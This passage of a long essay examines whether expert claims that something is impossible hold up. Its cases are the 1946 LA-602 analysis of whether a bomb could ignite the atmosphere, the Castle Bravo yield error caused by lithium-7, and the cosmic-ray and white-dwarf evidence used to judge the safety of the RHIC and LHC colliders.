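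Part of his complaint is that the stories are less clear-cut than their retellings. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy provoked Szilard to look for a way to release it, but Ord's main text presents Szilard's discovery of the chain reaction the next morning as if it were a coincidence. Ord says in a footnote that the exact timing is in dispute and that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. Around 1930 Rutherford had told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, but Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether he meant it seriously.

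Retellings still introduce errors. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to a recent book on AI risk, asks what physical argument led Fermi to think a chain reaction unlikely, and suggests the idea may just have felt crazy to him. It does not mention his doubt about the number of neutrons, which was a real argument about a question still open in January 1939. It also calls Hitler Germany's "new chancellor" at the time, though he had been in office for six years.

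Aird also argues that Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may have been good, since things with a ten per cent chance do happen one time in ten. A critic replied below the post that an expert who calls ten per cent "remote" misleads listeners as badly as one whose forecast is wrong. Both points are fair. A single outcome cannot show whether Fermi's estimate was good, but the word "remote" and his first reaction to Szilard's proposal suggested that precautions were unnecessary, although a ten per cent chance clearly justified them.

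Aird's most serious objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky chose cases that fitted their point, so the cases cannot show how often experts are wrong. Suppose that experts have made 1,000 confident claims that some technology is impossible. Even if 99 per cent of the claims were right, there would be ten failures, and a writer could find four good examples among them, just as he could if 99 per cent were wrong. The examples would look equally impressive either way, so they can hardly help us tell how reliable the experts are.

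Some claims of impossibility in the history of the uranium chain reaction held up. Rutherford was right that bombarding lithium with protons in an accelerator would not yield useful energy. Szilard's colleagues were right that his early schemes would not work, and he was right to give up on indium. Natural uranium in the French tank could not sustain a chain reaction, and the same setup would still fail today. The physicist Wendell Furry was right in 1939 to dismiss as "eyewash" the idea that fission might blow up the world. Most retellings omit these claims because nothing dramatic followed from them.

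The chain reaction of 1942 refuted the rule that a limitation is permanent whenever competent people have measured it carefully and their colleagues agree. But one such case doesn't show how likely the next impossibility claim is to fail, and citing the chain reaction is not by itself a reason to doubt a claim. That requires identifying a specific weakness, such as a material that could be replaced or a threshold that is close to being reached.

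In this case, a physicist who read Harrington's article in May 1940 could have found the weakness by asking what was absorbing the neutrons and whether anything else would absorb fewer. Halban, Frisch and Koch had made the relevant measurements before anyone knew that uranium could split.

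## Igniting the atmosphere and the lithium-7 in Castle Bravo

Nuclear fusion, which heats the Sun, releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed, which in practice requires very high temperatures. When American physicists began designing a fission bomb in 1942, they knew it would be hotter than anything people had made before, and they had to predict what the heat would do to light elements nearby.

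In the 1940s, American weapons physicists concluded that no bomb could start a runaway fusion reaction in the air, and they were right. In 1954 they treated lithium-7, the more common of lithium's two natural isotopes, as nearly inert in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which exploded with two and a half times the predicted force. Both predictions concerned conditions that nobody had tested.

### Teller's question

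In 1942 about eight physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, met in Berkeley to work on the theory of the atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air if a fission bomb exploded in it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a lot of energy. If the bomb started such reactions, and they heated the surrounding air enough to start more, they might spread through the whole atmosphere.

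Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, described what followed in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called igniting the atmosphere a "terrible possibility" and took the matter to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller and Oppenheimer quickly accepted this, but that Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated the question as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb physicists a separate laboratory.

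Bethe had no measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had made any yet, and concludes that physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. Some indirect evidence came from deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that Teller wanted to use as fuel for a hydrogen bomb. The Berkeley group first thought that a fission bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but later found that this was very difficult. A deuterium nucleus contains one proton and a nitrogen nucleus seven, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance. Since fusion was hard to start even in one of the best materials for it, physicists had less reason to fear starting it by accident in air. But this comparison could not rule out ignition at a high enough temperature.

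At the Trinity test, the first test of the bomb, on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said that the idea never occurred to him that day, because he was worrying that a component he had helped to design would fail. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not possibly ignite the atmosphere, but that the risks had been greater at Trinity because the conclusions then had involved longer extrapolations from known facts.

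### The energy balance in LA-602

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in August 1946, a year after the test, in the secret Los Alamos report LA-602. They looked for a temperature at which fusion would heat the air faster than the air lost energy. If no such temperature exists, any hot region cools and the reaction stops.

For the gain, they calculated how much energy fusion would release per second for each nitrogen nucleus. In simplified form:

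gain = ½ × n × σ × v × E

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *E* is the energy that each reaction releases. The factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. The *cross section*, σ, is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. Physicists measure it in barns, each equal to 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The density of air determines *n*, and the temperature determines *v*, so most of the uncertainty was in σ and *E*.

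Hot nuclei lose energy when they collide with electrons, and the electrons emit X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. The X-rays carry the energy away because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the rate of loss for each temperature of the nuclei by finding the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it. This half of the calculation used the theory of electric forces, which physicists understood well.

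They called the loss divided by the gain the *safety factor*. If it is above 1 at every temperature, the air cannot ignite. Because they had no measured value for the gain, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever their knowledge was doubtful.

| Uncertain point | What they assumed | Why this exaggerates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| How often colliding nitrogen nuclei react | A cross section of about 2 barns, the full geometrical size of the nuclei | It counts every collision as a reaction |
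| How far electrical repulsion keeps slower nuclei apart | In one version of the calculation, that it makes no difference | Slower nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse |
| How much energy a reaction releases | 17.7 million electron volts (MeV) every time | Many of the possible reactions release less |
| Where that energy goes | All of it heats the air on the spot | Fast particles carry some of it elsewhere |

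They also considered other fuels. Oxygen and argon nuclei are more stable than nitrogen nuclei and would yield little energy. Ordinary air contains little hydrogen, but a bomb over the ocean could raise clouds of steam, so they checked reactions between nitrogen and hydrogen nuclei and found them less dangerous.

At lower temperatures, the loss was thousands of times the gain. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air around it to a few million degrees.

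The safety factor of 1.6 was a lower limit, although Konopinski, Marvin and Teller described its fall as "disquieting". The true gain could only be smaller than the one they assumed, so the true safety factor could only be larger. Because the gain is proportional to the cross section, nitrogen would have needed a cross section of more than 3.2 barns to ignite, even with every other assumption at its most dangerous.

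The choice of 2 barns had a physical basis. Nitrogen nuclei moving fast enough to overcome their repulsion have wavelengths much shorter than their own diameter, so the target they present can't be much larger than their geometrical size. A nucleus can present a much larger target to a slow neutron, which behaves like a wave much wider than the nucleus. Boron, for example, captures slow neutrons over an area far greater than the size of its nucleus.

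### Why a bigger bomb would not help

A bomb would also have to heat enough air, a sphere about 57 metres in radius, to more than 100 billion degrees. In the most dangerous reaction, fast helium nuclei carry off most of the energy, and at these temperatures they travel about 57 metres before transferring it to the air. If the hot region were much smaller, most of the energy would escape into the cold air outside. The nuclei in the sphere would contain as much energy as 23,000 megatons of TNT. This is more than a million times the yield of the Trinity bomb and about 460 times that of the largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961.

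Bomb size is a weak safeguard, however, because people can build bigger bombs. The required size also depends on the reaction. If two nitrogen nuclei turned into carbon and oxygen, the products would stop sooner because they carry more charge, and a sphere 7 metres in radius would be enough. By the same arithmetic, heating it would take only about 40 megatons, and the Soviet bomb released about 50. No bomb could put all its energy into the surrounding nuclei, but the margin is much smaller. The energy balance is a better safeguard, because this reaction releases less energy and so has an even higher safety factor.

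A large fireball also loses energy through inverse Compton scattering. X-rays from a small fireball escape at once, but many of those from a large one hit electrons on the way out. The electrons are so hot that the X-rays usually gain energy from these collisions and carry it away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that this energy loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible even for bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

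Enlarging the Chicago pile reduced the share of neutrons that leaked out. Size has the opposite effect on a fireball in air once it is large enough to hold its helium nuclei, because further growth mainly adds to its energy losses.

Wiescher and Langanke instead write that the report's abstract acknowledged a continuing danger from more powerful bombs, and they quote its statement that such temperatures would require bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes more of the abstract, which goes on to say that even bombs of the required size could not ignite the atmosphere, because of Compton scattering. Wiescher and Langanke also write that the estimated safety margin shrank as bombs became more powerful. The gap between what bombs could do and what ignition would take did shrink, but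 the energy balance does not depend on the size of the bomb.

### The report's reservations

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended more cautiously than they began. They admitted a "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning might sustain itself, and wrote that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why the data were wanted. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. This was better evidence than the bomb tests because it also applies to bombs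 that nobody has built. A test that fails to ignite the atmosphere shows only that the bomb tested was not enough.

Their other reservation was that even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock and radioactive contamination might be catastrophic for the whole world. This concern was reasonable, because fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres, at 17.7 MeV per reaction, would release about 1.5 million megatons. A proof that the reaction must stop somewhere would therefore not have been enough to rule out a worldwide disaster.

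The safety factor answers this worry as well, though they did not spell it out. Suppose a bomb puts an amount of energy *B* into a region of air, and the air then cools. Everything it loses must come either from the bomb or from fusion. If the loss is always at least 1.6 times the gain, then:

total loss = B + total gain ≤ B + (total loss ÷ 1.6)

The total loss is therefore at most about 2.7 times *B*, so fusion adds at most about 1.7 times the energy that the bomb put into the air. The same arithmetic applies to a fission chain with *k* below 1. A reaction in the air could release a catastrophic amount of energy only if the bomb had already supplied a similar amount.

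### "Three in a million"

Most people first heard about the question in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) reports that he finds it hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected Buck's account. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head"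 and called it "far, far too large".

It's also unclear how far to trust the interview. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's remarks in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Later writers have changed the number. Horgan gives the odds as "slightly less" than one in three million, about a ninth of the figure Buck printed.

LA-602 remained secret until 1973, so for 14 years the public could read that scientists had accepted a chance of about three in a million of destroying the world, but not the detailed argument for why it would not happen. In 1940, by contrast, secrecy kept readers of Harrington's article from seeing the evidence that a danger was real.

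### Dudley's article and the replies

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He described a runaway reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. Bethe replied in the same journal that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

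Bethe argued that if air at every temperature loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, a thousand tests are no more likely to ignite the atmosphere than one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) emphasizes that a claim of impossibility holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so a person can still be unsure whether Bethe's argument is right. But by 1975 Bethe had more to rely on than his own 1942 calculation or the assumptions in LA-602.

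Some of that evidence is in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter that Roger Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, sent to the US government in December 1975. Nitrogen nuclei need about 8.6 MeV to overcome their repulsion and fuse. Batzel cited recent measurements near that energy, in which the reaction's cross section fell at lower energies as theory predicted. He also noted that some stars have the required ingredients, high temperatures, and billions of years in which to react, yet astronomers had seen no sign that nitrogen burns unusually easily in them. This is a better argument from nature than Rutherford's, because stars are much hotter than anything in the Earth's crust.

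His staff had also simulated the explosion with deliberately extreme assumptions. They set the nitrogen cross section at five times the geometrical value for energies high enough to overcome the repulsion between nuclei, and kept it at 1 barn even at energies far below that. They made the other reactions 10 to 1,000 times as likely as measurements indicated. In the simulation, they released 375 megatons in a fraction of a microsecond. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion.

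Batzel gave another argument that does not depend on how fast nitrogen reacts. LA-602 assumes that X-rays escape from the hot air, but a big enough fireball would trap them, as the inside of a star does. The energy released would then have to fill the region with radiation as well as heat the nuclei, and the energy needed for the radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature. Batzel calculated that burning all the nitrogen in a volume of air would bring it to less than 1,500 electron volts, or about 17 million degrees, with over 99 per cent of the energy in radiation. Making it ten times hotter would take about 10,000 times as much energy, which the nitrogen does not contain. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had made the same point more briefly in 1946.

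Batzel ran Livermore, a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons, so he had a stake in the question. But he cited measurements published in journals, where physicists with no connection to the laboratory could check them.

Batzel's calculations for the ocean were less general. His staff simulated a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than 100 times the natural concentration of deuterium. Fusion added only 0.006 per cent to the explosion's energy before it stopped. The reaction also failed to spread in a simulated sea of pure heavy water. These results seem to suggest that fusion could not spread through any sea.

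Four years later, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a more thorough analysis. Instead of simulating particular explosions, they worked out what conditions a self-spreading nuclear detonation would need. They found that no explosion of any size could start one in the Earth's actual air or oceans, but that an ocean with 20 times the natural concentration of deuterium could burn if something released about 20 million megatons in it. Batzel's staff had simulated a sea with much more deuterium than that, but their explosion was 500 megatons, 40,000 times smaller. Their result was correct for an explosion of that size but did not extend to every size.

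The oceans are still safe from ignition by a nuclear bomb. People can build larger bombs, but even those would not ignite the ocean as it is. Adding enough deuterium could make ignition possible, but nobody can change the ocean's composition that much. The argument therefore depends on smooth extension for bomb size (the limit still holds for larger bombs) and fixed conditions for the ocean's composition (it will not change enough to matter).

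### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Physicists expected a yield of about six megatons, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, but the bomb released 15 megatons.

The fusion fuel contained lithium as well as deuterium. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it splits and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing.

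Sitaker (2016), in *Lithium fission energy*, quotes an explanation of the designers' reasoning. They expected lithium-7 to absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which decays into two helium nuclei over seconds. A nuclear explosion ends long before that, so the lithium-7 would not affect the yield. This reasoning is correct for slow neutrons.

A neutron with enough energy breaks lithium-7 almost instantly into a helium nucleus, a tritium nucleus and a neutron. This takes about 2.5 MeV, so neutrons with less energy can never do it, however many there are. Deuterium-tritium fusion releases neutrons of about 14 MeV, well above the threshold. The lithium-7 in Castle Bravo therefore supplied extra fuel and replaced the neutrons it absorbed, although the designers had expected it to use up neutrons and produce nothing useful.

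The explosion pulverized coral and carried it into the air, and it came down as radioactive fallout on the people of Rongelap and Utirik atolls, who suffered radiation sickness. American forces evacuated them within about three days. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru* (*Lucky Dragon No. 5*). All 23 crew members developed acute radiation syndrome, and the chief radioman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died six months later.

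A six-megaton explosion would also have produced fallout, so lithium-7 was not the sole cause of these injuries, but the explosion was much larger than planned. Neither the air nor the ocean ignited, yet the fallout harmed people more than 100 kilometres from Bikini. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had warned in 1946 that contamination from a reaction could do great harm even if the reaction stopped.

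### Why only one of the results extended

Bravo's yield was 2.5 times what its physicists had predicted. An error that large would have exceeded the lowest safety factor in LA-602, which was only 1.6, but this doesn't show that the atmosphere survived by luck. The predicted yield of six megatons was a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the 1.6 using the most dangerous value for each uncertain quantity they could identify, so any error in those values would almost certainly mean that the air was safer than they calculated.

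This method is called worst-case bounding. It can extend a result to untested conditions even when nobody knows the true value of a quantity the result depends on, as long as the value cannot exceed a known limit and the result holds even at that limit. In 1946 nobody knew the cross section for nitrogen fusion, but the size of the nuclei gave a limit for it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did the calculation for every temperature in the range, so they also ruled out an ignition threshold anywhere in it. Observations of hot air cooling at lower temperatures could not have ruled one out.

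For lithium-7, the designers resolved the uncertainty in the other direction. They assumed that it would do almost nothing, which gives the lowest yield. That assumption is cautious for checking whether the bomb will work but reckless for deciding how far away people need to be. A single yield calculation can't be cautious for both purposes. Fermi and Szilard had run into a similar ambiguity in 1939, when both wanted to be conservative about the chain reaction but drew opposite conclusions.

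A safety calculation for Bravo could have started from the fact that a 14 MeV neutron has more than five times the energy needed to break up lithium-7, so conservation of energy does not prevent the reaction. Until someone had shown that the reaction was rare, the cautious assumption would have been that every lithium-7 nucleus might produce tritium. This would have raised the estimated yield and given a reason to move people further away or measure the reaction first.

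Worst-case bounding covers only the processes someone has thought of. The physicist Percy Bridgman raised this problem with Bethe in March 1946, before a planned underwater test. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far from known conditions. Bravo partly supports his doubt, since the designers left out a reaction rather than using a slightly inaccurate number.

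LA-602 was less exposed to this kind of mistake because its assumptions covered whole groups of reactions at once. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei released 17.7 MeV of usable energy, which allowed for all the ways two such nuclei might react, including any that nobody had studied. Only one reaction on their list could release more, and it would give off the energy mainly as gamma rays, which would escape. An unknown reaction between two nitrogen nuclei therefore could not have invalidated their result the way the lithium-7 reaction invalidated the prediction for Bravo. A different kind of process still could have, so they were right to ask for more work.

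## Particle colliders and the evidence from cosmic rays

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to calculate how air would behave at temperatures nobody had ever seen it reach. Physicists who build particle colliders have faced similar fears with better evidence, because collisions like theirs have occurred naturally for billions of years. A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them head-on. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, started up in 2008 and mostly collides protons.

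### What people feared

According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the legal side of the dispute, the alarm began in 1999, when people suggested that RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, and then joined three others in a safety review. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered black holes and two other ways a collision might destroy the Earth.

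A black hole trapped inside the Earth might consume the planet. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to form one. The question came up again with the LHC because some physicists had proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and that gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If so, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes lose energy as radiation, and such a small one should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody had observed this radiation, so critics asked what would happen if the black holes lasted.

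The second fear concerned *strangelets*. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Physicists have speculated that matter with a large share of a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of it, a strangelet, might then convert the nuclei it touched into strange matter, and eventually the whole planet. Jaffe and colleagues identified four requirements for this and thought each unlikely to be met. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, lumps small enough for a collider to make must last, they must have a negative charge (ordinary nuclei would repel a positive one), and the collider must be able to make them. All four are necessary for the disaster, so each is relevant in Sandberg's sense, and showing that any one is impossible would rule it out.

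Finally, empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough disturbance could then trigger *vacuum decay*, in which a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### Matching a collider with a cosmic ray

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that travel through space at close to the speed of light. The right measure for comparing them with a collider's beams is the energy concentrated in a pair of colliding particles, counting only the part that can go into making new particles, because that is the energy that might trigger a new process. Total energy is the wrong measure because, as Jaffe and colleagues point out, it would rank hitting a fastball as far more dangerous than any collider experiment.

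By design, each LHC proton carries 7 TeV (a TeV is a trillion electron volts). The two protons have equal and opposite momentum, so the debris as a whole does not have to move, and all 14 TeV is available. A cosmic ray usually hits a particle at rest. The debris must keep moving forward to conserve momentum, and most of the energy goes into that motion. For a proton of energy *E* that hits a proton at rest, the available energy is approximately:

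available energy = √(2 × m × E)

Here *m* is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 0.00094 TeV. To match the LHC, the available energy must be 14 TeV, so:

E = 14² ÷ (2 × 0.00094) ≈ 104,000 TeV ≈ 10¹⁷ electron volts

A cosmic-ray proton needs about 15,000 times the energy of an LHC proton to produce an equally violent collision, and many have more. The most energetic cosmic rays reach about 10²⁰ electron volts, which for a proton gives about 430 TeV of energy available in the collision.

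*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), written by CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, estimates how many of these natural collisions have occurred. It calculates that about 250,000 cosmic rays of at least 10¹⁷ electron volts hit the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. It expected each of the LHC's two main detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. The Earth has therefore already undergone as many collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes would produce. The equivalent figure is about a billion programmes for the Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and about 10³¹ for all the stars in the visible universe together.

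These counts treat every cosmic ray as a single proton, but some are heavier nuclei, which divide their energy among many particles. An iron nucleus contains 56 protons and neutrons, so it needs 56 times as much energy as a proton to match the LHC. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated that in one typical case, cosmic rays would produce black holes about 300 times less often if they were all iron than if they were all protons. Even with a correction that large, cosmic-ray collisions on the Earth alone would still be equivalent to hundreds of LHC programmes.

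The natural counterpart of a RHIC collision is a collision between heavy nuclei, which is rarer. Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Physicists expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions has destroyed the vacuum here, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

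### Fast debris and slow debris

Collisions with the same available energy can differ in how fast their products move. Anything a cosmic ray creates by hitting a particle at rest flies onward at great speed. A black hole made this way would cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. At the LHC, the same black hole might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. According to CERN's public statement *Safety of the LHC*, black holes without electric charge would pass harmlessly through the Earth if cosmic rays produced them, but could remain if the LHC produced them. The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is therefore not enough to show that the LHC is safe.

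The difference in speed matters for strangelets but not for vacuum decay, since a bubble would expand wherever it started and however fast the debris was moving. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. But a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar soil before it slowed down enough to do harm.

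Other physicists, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, therefore considered interstellar space, where two cosmic rays sometimes collide almost head-on. Any strangelets produced would be slow, and newly forming stars would sweep them up, turn into strange matter and explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be extremely rare. This argument has a different weakness, because it fails if strangelets decay before a star can collect them.

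To explain away both pieces of evidence, a sceptic has to assume that strangelets form only in unusual circumstances, such as at rest in collisions between gold nuclei, and that they live long enough to do harm in a laboratory but not long enough to reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues doubted such assumptions, and pointed out that no evidence can set a limit on the risk if one allows arbitrarily bad physics. They relied mainly on theoretical reasons to think that a dangerous strangelet could not form.

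Ellis and colleagues developed one of those reasons for the LHC. Breaking up a strangelet would take about as much energy as breaking up a nucleus, and a temperature of some tens of billions of degrees supplies that much. Measurements at RHIC showed that its collisions produce particles in the proportions expected at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC would be at least as hot, and its debris would contain a lower net density of the protons and neutrons that strangelets need to form. This is a well-supported case of smooth extension, because physicists knew why strangelets were unlikely at RHIC and the same reason applies more strongly at higher energies.

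### Why physicists turned to dead stars

Giddings and Mangano looked for objects that would stop even fast-moving black holes. They began with black holes that carry an electric charge, as most would at first, because charged quarks would produce them. Ordinary electric forces slow any charged particle in matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop those of well over 100 TeV. Both have survived, so charged black holes pose no danger.

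A neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity, and neither the Earth nor the Sun would stop a fast one. It is hard to explain how a black hole could be both neutral and permanent. The process by which it would lose its charge relies on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking's radiation, so a theory in which black holes do not evaporate would probably leave them charged. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge without evaporating, but they could not strictly rule one out, so they assumed that black holes could be both neutral and permanent.

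They therefore looked at white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A particle crossing a white dwarf meets more than a million times as much matter as one crossing the Earth. This would be enough to stop the neutral black holes in question. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron, a white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 of these black holes in ten million years.

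Strong magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so only white dwarfs with weak fields count as evidence. Giddings and Mangano named eight that were heavy enough, had weak enough fields and were at least about 100 million years old. Some were over a billion years old.

How fast a black hole would grow in the Earth or in a white dwarf depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to the ordinary one. If the change happens at less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it happens at more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed the white dwarfs that astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them.

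They assumed the fastest physically possible growth for the Earth and the slowest for the white dwarfs. No single estimate could have been cautious for both purposes, as was also true of the yield of Castle Bravo.

Neutron stars, which are much denser still, provided another check. Their strong magnetic fields keep most energetic cosmic rays from reaching the surface. But many neutron stars orbit an ordinary star, and cosmic rays that hit this companion could produce neutral black holes, which would pass through the magnetic field and into the neutron star. Giddings and Mangano concluded that these black holes would destroy the neutron star within about ten million years, yet some such pairs are a billion years old. This evidence is weaker if cosmic rays consist mainly of heavy nuclei.

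### Why this record is better evidence than Rutherford's

Rutherford and Frisch had also argued from what happens in nature, but no natural rock resembles a stack of purified graphite and uranium. The collider argument starts from natural collisions at least as energetic as the artificial ones. In energy, the known conditions already include the new ones, so nobody needs to assume that a result still holds at higher energies. We would already have seen the effects of any threshold between ordinary collisions and those at the LHC, because cosmic rays passed it long ago.

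Physicists still have to extrapolate wherever natural and artificial collisions differ, such as in the speed of the products or the use of gold instead of iron. These differences are specific enough to investigate one at a time. When the speed of the products turned out to matter, physicists could look for other objects in which it would not.

The harm must also be noticeable. The natural reactor at Oklo left almost no trace, but a black hole that consumed a white dwarf would release an explosive amount of energy. If this happened regularly, astronomers would find no old white dwarfs.

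### Observer selection

Our own survival is problematic as evidence because if a disaster had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it. People will therefore always find that their planet has survived, whether such disasters are rare or common. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our existence does not even seem to rule out a universe in which vacuum decay typically sterilizes each region every 10,000 years and we have just been very lucky.

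This does not affect evidence from objects whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom note that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and that many stars are more than ten billion years old. The white dwarfs in the later black-hole argument are the same kind of evidence. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out this way because the bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another star before it reached them.

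Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit the possible rate of vacuum decay. If disasters sterilize regions of space at random, on average once in a time τ, the fraction of regions that survive for a time *t* is e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. They combined this reasoning with estimates of when habitable planets form and concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is at least 1.1 billion years.

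They rounded this to at most one disaster per billion years. They combined that limit with the RHIC review's estimate that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, which gives a risk from colliders of less than 10⁻¹² per year.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that this reasoning fails for most of the disasters they listed. A strangelet can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If planets face the same yearly risk no matter when they form, their formation dates provide no evidence about that risk. Kent is right about strangelets and black holes, but the other planets and the old stars already provide evidence about those. His objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, where the argument is most needed, because vacuum decay could destroy a region of space before its planets formed as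 well as after.

Kent also argued that the factor of 1,000 could be as low as 10 under the most cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The change hardly matters for vacuum decay, because Hut and Rees estimated that natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by a factor of about 10³⁶. Kent added that even 10⁻¹² is not reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations.

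### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this gap in the case for its safety. Ord and colleagues took the episode as an example of a general problem. A safety report gives the probability of harm on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

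The vertical bar means "given that". When the reported risk is extremely low, the second half of the formula can be much larger than the first. Suppose a report gives a probability of one in a billion, one in a thousand such reports contains a serious flaw, and harm would follow in one in a thousand of the flawed cases. The resulting risk, shown in the first row of the table, is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

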